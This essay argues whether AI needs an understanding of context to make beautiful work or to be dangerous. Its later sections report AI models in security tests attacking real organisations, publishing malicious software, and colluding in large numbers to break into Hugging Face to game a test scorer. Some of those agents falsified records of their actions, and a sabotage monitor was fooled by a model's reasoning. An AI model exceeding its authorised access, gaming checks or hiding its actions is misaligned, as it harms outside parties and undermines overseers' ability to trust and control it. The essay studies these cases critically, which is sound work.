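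Even if Walton is right about every work, the maker may not need to grasp the context. He gave four considerations for deciding which category is correct: how many of the work's features are standard for it, whether the work is better when perceived in it, whether the artist intended it, and whether the artist's society recognised it. Only the artist's intention requires a maker with a mind. The philosopher Allen Carlson later applied Walton's idea to nature, which has no artist. He argued that natural science supplies the correct categories, so that a whale seen as a mammal has different qualities from a whale seen as a fish. On this view, beauty requires context, but that context can come entirely from the world and the audience.

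### Choices and intentions

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Chiang (2024) describes art as the result of many choices. A 10,000-word story involves something like 10,000 choices, most of them small, while a 100-word prompt involves about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative.

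Chiang allows that someone who uses an image generator can still deserve to be called an artist. His example is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising his prompts again and again, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang doubts that companies want to build tools for people who work this way, because the products sell by giving users much more than they put in.

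Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but it isn't happy to see anyone. A dog can express that happiness without words. He sees art as communication too, and a work is new partly because a particular person is saying it at a particular moment in someone else's life.

Chiang's remark about averages is the weakest part of his argument. Sampling from a language model's probabilities can produce a thief or a river as a metaphor for time, but never a blend of the two. AlphaGo learned from human games and still played a move that was nothing like an average of them. Counting choices also works poorly for photography, which he discusses. A great photograph may owe a lot to thousands of decisions about light and framing, but a lucky snapshot can be beautiful too.

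Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, suggest why the argument about intention still appeals to people. Museums teach visitors to read a work in two ways, as evidence of the circumstances that produced it and as an expression of something timeless about being human. Chatbot text has no definite origin, so it is hard to read as evidence of its circumstances. Hullman et al. also warn that critics who assume a machine's work lacks whatever they are looking for will learn nothing by examining it.

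Chiang writes that a generated image "might be exquisitely rendered", and his main objection is that the person who typed the prompt can't claim credit for this. This concerns artistic achievement, meaning what somebody accomplished in making a work, and a work can be beautiful even if that person accomplished little. In an example the philosopher Denis Dutton gave in 1979, two people admire a dazzling piano recording, then learn that an engineer sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but they were wrong about what the pianist had done.

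Achievement seems to require some grasp of context, because people accomplish things by understanding a problem and what would count as solving it. But someone who accepts this can still find a program's sonnet lovely, even if they consider it no achievement, or only its makers' achievement. A defender of premise 4 could restrict the premise to achievement. The conclusion would then be that AI systems can't achieve anything artistically, though they could still produce many beautiful things.

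### Blind comparisons of poems

Experiments can test whether people find anything written by language models beautiful, and the fairest ones hide who wrote each piece. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and used the first five it produced for each poet, regardless of quality.

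*AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, a release from the study's publisher, describes two experiments. In the first, 1,634 people each saw ten poems and guessed which were written by humans, and they did slightly worse than chance. In the second, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems generally rated the AI poems more highly than the human ones.

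The computer scientist Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read all 50 AI poems and found hardly an original thought or phrase in them. One consisted of lines from the start of *The Canterbury Tales*. Nearly all the others had regular metre and simple rhymes, whichever poet ChatGPT was supposed to be imitating. He calculated that a reader could sort about 88% of the poems correctly by attributing to ChatGPT any that was a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB.

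Porter and Machery thought people preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and Davis agrees. Readers complained more often that the human poems didn't make sense, and about 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Davis suspects that more accessible poets, such as Kipling or Frost, would have done better against ChatGPT. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025) describes a similar confusion with other kinds of text. Readers found the AI version easier to read about 70% of the time, but tended to assume the easier text was the human one.

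The poetry study shows that poems by a fairly weak model could please inexperienced readers. It is much weaker evidence of what informed judges would find beautiful, though the participants with more experience of poetry were not measurably better at telling the poems apart.

### Trained writers against trained models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used better-informed judges. They paid 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing $75 per passage to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. Each writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and details of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

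The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. Nobody judged their own work. The researchers also made a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the author's complete works, excluding the passages that the task was based on.

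The study reports odds ratios, which can make a difference sound larger than it is. If readers choose the AI passage in 74% of pairs, the odds are 74 to 26 (about 2.8) for the AI passage and 26 to 74 (about 0.35) for the human one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for the fine-tuned model, and the other percentages follow from the reported odds ratios.

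| | Prompted: closer to the author's style | Prompted: better written | Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 29% (0.16) | about 27% (0.13) | 74% (8.16) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers | about 51% (1.06) | about 57% (1.82) | 80% (16.65) | 70% (5.42) |

The trained writers clearly preferred human work to that of ordinary chatbots, but moderately preferred the fine-tuned model's work to human work. They agreed with one another fairly well. General readers hardly agreed with one another, so their figures reflect a slight shared tendency among very different tastes.

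Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing bad habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones, and the density of clichés partly explained why trained writers disliked the text it detected. The extra training material was an author's books, which told the model nothing about the reader's situation or current events. The prompted models' most damaging fault was apparently a style that developers had trained into them, and further training could remove it without changing the code.

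This is the best evidence that informed judges can value a language model's prose, but it has limits. The fine-tuned models contributed only 30 passages, and the researchers compared each with three human ones. The human writers were imitating somebody else, which they hadn't trained to do, and they might do better in their own voices. Someone had also already decided what would happen in each passage. A novelist has to decide what is worth telling and keep it coherent for hundreds of pages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say models of the time could not do this on their own.

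The best-known follow-up is a quiz that Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published in *The New York Times* on 9 March 2026. Tures, who took the quiz, reports in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* that readers chose between two passages in each of five pairs. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues count this as independent support, but it replicates their study only loosely. The readers were volunteers. The journalists, quoted in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, also explain that the AI was asked to choose a strong piece of existing writing and produce its own version, so the human writer had already found the idea.

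Roose and Thompson set out to test the claim that AI can't be creative because it lacks worldly experience. Text-only models have performed poorly on smell and movement, but a short passage can evidently please people without revealing this weakness.

### What the label changes

Readers like a work less when they believe a machine made it. Porter and Machery told some of their 696 participants that the poems they were rating were by AI, and told others that the poems were by people. According to Nature Asia, participants who were told the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 qualities, whether or not that was true.

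Images produce the same effect. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) describes an experiment in which 119 people each rated 28 pictures. For each person, the researchers randomly labelled half the pictures "AI-made" and half "human-made", so the pictures themselves cannot explain any difference in ratings. People rated pictures about half a standard deviation lower when they had the AI label. The effect was largest for how expensive the picture seemed, followed by how much skill it showed. *Dancing robots* reports that people also rated choreography as less beautiful when they believed a computer had generated it.

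A formalist would call this prejudice, because the lines and colours are the same. Followers of Walton and Dutton could call it a reasonable response to new information. The large effects on price and skill support them, since a picture that took no skill to make does show less skill. But the AI label also lowered participants' ratings of how bright and colourful the pictures were, and no theory of art makes a picture's brightness depend on who made it. At least some of the effect must therefore be a general dislike that affects all the ratings.

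*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (2025), a review of the psychology of art, reports that information about a human artist increases non-experts' interest in a work and their understanding of it more than their pleasure in it.

Blind tests therefore leave out who made the work, which people usually know in ordinary life and care about. These tests are the relevant evidence on whether a system can make things that people find beautiful, but whether people will treasure those things also depends on who they are told made them.

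### Good works that resemble each other

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, while others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing who had received help. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than unaided ones, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the unaided ones.

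In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' answers are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They then converted the answers into vectors and measured the similarity between pairs, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

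The most quoted example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. When 1,250 answers from 25 models were plotted, most fell into a cluster comparing time to a river, and a smaller cluster compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the scale makes the answers look more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues had mentioned for comparison that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang's tests. The answers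 do converge somewhat, but less than the raw scores make it appear. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as only a guide to the scale.

The metaphors looked no more varied in the reanalysis. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original researchers' data, from 43 models, 90.2% did, and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers formed one big group and some scattered small ones. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

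Nobody knows how this compares with people. The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and many human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but they did not use the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Why the whole can narrow

An AI's answers can each please the person who reads them even as the answers overall become less varied, because each reader usually sees only one. If a hundred people ask for a poem about time, each may be delighted with a poem that compares time to a river, and only someone who read all hundred would be bored. Doshi and Hauser describe this as a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the AI's ideas, but writers collectively produce less varied work.

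Training can push in the same direction. Suppose raters give river metaphors an average of 7.1 out of 10 and candle metaphors 7.0. A model that only maximises its score should choose the river every time, although readers would lose almost nothing if it chose the candle half the time. In practice the effect is less extreme, because developers limit how far this kind of training can move a model. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers considerably less varied than training on examples did. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention other possibilities, such as shared training data and models that learn from each other's output.

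Lack of context does play a part. A chatbot answering one person normally has no access to what it has just told thousands of others. A poet at a workshop who had heard nine poems about rivers would probably avoid writing a tenth, but the chatbot is like a poet who writes alone each time and remembers nothing.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried describing such context to models in their prompts. One prompt asked models to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach. Another asked for startling imagery from a poet who avoids clichés. With these prompts, the most common idea on a topic fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%. The gain is smaller than it sounds, because many more answers became impossible to classify and the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase. Still, the prompts would have made no difference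 if models were inherently unable to use such context, so at least some of the sameness comes from what models are given and what their training rewards.

Walton's account suggests that sameness could eventually affect individual works as well. Once almost every poem about time compares it to a river, the river becomes a standard feature of such poems, and readers stop noticing it. The next poem might match the first word for word and still seem dull to anyone who has read the others.

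## Does a machine have to understand its situation to be dangerous?

Premise 4 is that posing a threat, like making something beautiful, requires a grasp of broad context. One of Jaron Lanier's examples counts against this, although people who think AI is harmless often cite him on the brittleness of software. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk for the website Edge, Lanier (2014) imagined that someone had found a way to print cheap drones that could kill people. He thought it would make little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent out swarms of them, and that with enough drones even a random process could do the same damage. In his view the problem was the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world.

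A random process understands nothing, so the example implies that a machine can be dangerous without understanding its situation. Lanier had other reasons for not worrying about AI. He thought no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such drones, and that talk of AI distracted people from the political problem of controlling dangerous devices. He did worry about recommendation engines, which understand very little. They suggest what people should read or whom they should date, and people tend to accept the suggestions because they have nothing to compare them with. Their choices then become the data for further suggestions. Lanier expected this to produce "a rise of nonsense" and mass incompetence, which he contrasted with the killer machines of the *Terminator* films.

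The drones show that a weapon's controller can be stupid, but they make the controller's abilities seem less important than they are. A thousand drones flying at random would probably kill far fewer people than a thousand that could find a crowd. A program that does harm over the internet needs no special hardware, because banks, hospitals and power companies already use the same network. The damage it does depends largely on how well it chooses its actions.

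### What an objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) replied to Lanier in *Of myths and moonshine* that the concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not machines becoming conscious. By quality he meant how well a decision can be expected to serve the system's objective. That objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. A capable enough system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes the main steps of this argument.

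Russell then gave a more mathematical reason for concern. He argued that if a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

For example, suppose an AI system runs a factory whose output, *x*, can be at most 10 + *y*, where *y* is the amount of pollution it releases, from 0 to 100. The system's only objective is to make *x* as large as possible, so it chooses *y* = 100 and gets *x* = 110. If people actually value *x* − 2*y*, this result is worth 110 − 200 = −90 to them, while producing 10 units with no pollution would have been worth 10.

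When output is as high as the pollution allows, the value to people is (10 + *y*) − 2*y* = 10 − *y*, so every step that improves the system's objective makes people worse off. A less capable optimiser that stopped at *y* = 20 would leave them with −10. With this objective, a more capable one would do more harm because it would raise *y* further.

None of this depends on what the system knows about pollution. A program with no information about lungs would choose *y* = 100, and so would one that could predict every case of asthma, unless the asthma reduced output.

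Russell wrote only that this will "often" happen, and there are exceptions. If pollution did nothing for output, the system would have no reason to increase it. If a filter kept *y* below 5, people would lose at most 5. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, argues that a system is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, and that no real system does.

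Uncertainty does make a difference, but it may not be enough. Suppose the authorities might close the factory, which would reduce its output to zero, and each unit of pollution adds one percentage point to the chance of that. Expected output is then

(10 + *y*)(1 − *y*/100),

which is highest at *y* = 45, where it is about 30. The system now stops well short of the extreme. But if the pollution escapes whether or not the factory closes, the expected value to people is about 30 − 90 = −60, which is still far worse than 10. The risk of closure makes the system careful about output, and people benefit only as far as their interests happen to coincide with that.

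It is less clear how well the argument applies to a language model. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score, but it doesn't follow that the finished model tries to maximise that score, or anything else. Russell's argument shows that strong optimisation of an incomplete objective can be dangerous without any failure of understanding, but not how many real systems behave like the factory.

### A trading program that could not stop

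An ordinary program can do a lot of damage without optimising anything. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

Knight had written new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that day. A technician forgot to copy it to one of eight servers, and that server still held an old function that Knight had not used since 2003. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and never retested the function. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old function on, so when orders with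 that setting reached the eighth server, the old function ran again and did not stop when an order was complete.

Over the next 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but the router sending out the trades never received this information. This is almost exactly what premise 2 describes, because none of the instructions running on that server depended on the most important fact about an order, which was whether it was complete.

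The damage also reached people who had no dealings with Knight. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Knight Capital's trading software shows that a program can cause serious harm without understanding its situation. The software was dangerous because it was fast, had access to the market and lacked one piece of context. It was not AI in the modern sense, though, and the loss was far from a catastrophe for the world.

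### A search for poisons

In other cases, a person supplies the purpose. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described such a case in the paper *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Ekins's company used a machine-learning model to generate molecules that might become medicines, and normally had it avoid toxic ones. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers had it look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had generated thousands, including some known chemical weapons and others it predicted would be more poisonous.

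The model had information about molecules and their likely effects on the body, but none about wars, victims or the reason for the search. It didn't need any because the researchers understood those things. They didn't make any of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity may be wrong, and turning a proposed molecule into a weapon requires materials, skill and a way past legal controls. The study is therefore good evidence that a system can help with one step towards a terrible harm without understanding the step's purpose, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous without people who want to use it.

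### Would it break down, or would someone stop it?

A defender of the argument could accept all this and claim only that machines without a grasp of context cannot do great harm on their own, though they can cause accidents and help criminals. Lanier's point about brittleness supports this narrower claim. Conquering anything takes a long time and involves many surprises, so a program that fails when conditions change slightly should fail long before it conquers anything.

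This seems right for programs like Knight's. The software could repeat one mistake very quickly, but it couldn't raise more money when Knight ran short or find another route to the market if someone unplugged it. It was still harmful because it kept trading when it malfunctioned. Brittleness limits how far a faulty system can pursue a complicated plan, but it doesn't limit the damage the system can do with the access it already has.

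People may not notice a malfunction or stop it in time, so the defender cannot rely on human intervention either. At Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the old function was still on those servers and began to process orders there. The software did not resist them, but they had no quick way to find out what was wrong, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

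People can stop a dangerous system if someone is watching, understands what they see and has a working switch. If Russell is right about self-protection, a more capable system would be harder to stop, because it would resist being switched off so that it could finish its task. Knight's loss is not evidence either way, because Knight's software had no plans to protect.

### Understanding a purpose and pursuing it

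In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that AI stories resembling the King Midas myth contradict themselves, because they imagine a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand a simple request. He argued that a machine able to outwit every government would surely know that people who ask for more output don't want to be choked by the smoke from producing it.

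The usual reply, summarized in the title of Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, is that a system may understand perfectly what people meant and still do something else. If we give the factory system a complete and accurate account of what people value, it can calculate *x* − 2*y* for any plan. But if it still chooses between plans by *x* alone, it will choose *y* = 100. It might use its knowledge of people's wishes to predict when they will protest. Similarly, many people understand that sex evolved because it leads to children and still use contraception.

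This reply is sound, but it shows only that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Pinker's objection applies more strongly to systems that take requests in ordinary language. A language model has to use its knowledge of people to work out what a request means, and it could use the same knowledge to infer that "increase output" doesn't include poisoning the neighbours. Developers also reward models for answers that people approve of, which is a way of training them to do what people meant, and Russell's formula has no equivalent.

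Pinker is probably right that a very capable system would know what we wanted. But whether it would act on that knowledge depends on how its developers trained it, so neither side can settle the question by reasoning about intelligence in general. The best evidence comes from cases in which a system had reason to think it should stop.

### Claude on the real internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during security tests. In the exercises, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests,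 the models did have internet access.

Anthropic first said that the models attacked real systems mostly because they falsely believed the systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the models' own conduct would be at fault. In a longer assessment more than a month later, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed, and it now found biased reasoning and recklessness. The three models differed a good deal in how they treated their situation.

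Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued on the mistaken assumption that the company was part of the exercise and the attack was authorised. When researchers reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This resembles the car wash failures, in which models had learned that the car had to be at the car wash but didn't apply that fact until something prompted them to.

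After its assigned target shut down, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into outsiders' systems. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

The later assessment makes it look more like luck that the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which in July had seemed the most encouraging result. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It never did so when the company's name was fictional. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But its decisions may not be independent, in which case it could have continued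 for much longer.

A simple change to the instructions also fixed the problem in the reruns. When the instructions let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. It had persisted largely because it had no acceptable way to give up.

### What did Claude Mythos 5 believe?

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site where programmers get free code. It decided on this plan at around its 70th action and succeeded at around its 1,400th, after repeatedly failing to open the accounts it needed. The sort of brittle program that Lanier described would have stopped at the first obstacle. Fifteen real systems installed the software, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to firms that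 deliberately install new software to check it for threats.

Early on, the model wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise some genuine security certificates. It held this view from then on, and even treated the automated scanners that installed its software as scripted characters in the exercise.

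To test whether the model had simply misread the evidence, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the surrounding transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The same model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

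The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. That figure later fell to almost zero and was still there when the model published the software. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

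In another experiment, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to the plan. The share of reruns in which its reasoning included the possibility that the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

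Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and sometimes admitted the risk, so misreading its situation doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Knowing and not caring doesn't fully explain it either, since a plain statement did deter the model and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools meant to translate a model's internal activity into words hinted at unspoken doubt in some places, but they can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

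Something like momentum may partly explain this. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of the model's own work followed it.

Premise 2 is about how a system behaves. Mythos 5 came close to ignoring whether its target was real, across a wide range of evidence. It therefore partly fits premise 2, and this made it dangerous. If it had given proper weight to the signs that it was on the real internet, 15 outside systems would probably never have installed its software.

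These findings are limited because Anthropic was studying its own products, relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and restarted the models partway through tasks in which they had already begun to misbehave. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task, according to Anthropic's summary. Anthropic has not yet examined that case in the same depth, so nobody can say with confidence how the model understood its situation.

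The incidents also bear on the claim that people can stop a dangerous system. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed anything, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August. But the models were running without the safeguards used in Anthropic's public products, and tests suggest that one set of those safeguards would have blocked the three main attacks. A monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage would still have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

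### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report in August, as did two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents that were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking ability. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack.

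The agents spent most of their joint effort trying to make the test's automated scorer accept impossible tasks as solved. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. Protecting the company's interests was not part of that goal, just as protecting the neighbours' lungs was not part of the factory's.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly took part, although at least one judged the activity malicious and refused. If the agents' written reasoning is a fair guide, this is the clearest case of systems recognising that an action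 was unethical and doing it anyway. It is an example of the gap between understanding and pursuit that Bensinger described, and is hard to reconcile with the view that understanding is enough to make a system safe.

But the agents also made a serious mistake about their situation. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They didn't just submit those answers, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues say this belief was wrong. Agents that understood the test better could have cheated without attacking anyone, so the false belief helped lead to the break-in at another company.

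The agents' behaviour doesn't fit Russell's picture perfectly either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to others. An agent that simply maximised its own score would not do that. The agents' goals seem to have included the success of the group.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of some actions. In the cases they saw, when the agents reasoned about falsifying records, they always reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people.

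### Rerunning the attack in a simulation

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

The rates alone aren't enough to tell how the models understood their situation. It would be alarming if a model attacked targets it believed were real, whereas a model that correctly recognised a simulation would have had some reason to think nobody would get hurt, even if it exceeded its instructions. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

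Their lower rate is welcome, but it doesn't show what they would do on the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident from its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic has not yet assessed the incident, so it is too early to say how the model interpreted its situation.

### Changing people's minds

Some harms do seem to require attention to people. A system trying to talk someone out of their savings or into a conspiracy theory will usually fail unless it addresses that person's particular doubts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with a language model changed political opinions more than a fixed message did.

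People who volunteer for a study may be easier to persuade than the targets of a fraud, and giving an opinion in a survey is a small commitment compared with casting a vote or handing over life savings. But the same ability to persuade would be useful to a swindler or a propagandist, and a computer can hold thousands of conversations at once.

It is less obvious how much the systems need to know about the person they are trying to persuade. In the same study, giving the model personal information about the participant made little difference to how persuasive it was. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

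A persuasive system may therefore need only a shallow understanding of the person it is addressing. But it still has to recognise what that person is objecting to and supply relevant claims that aren't already in the conversation. A program that ignored everything outside its input could not do that, so if premise 4 is true of this kind of harm, premise 2 is false of the systems that can cause it.
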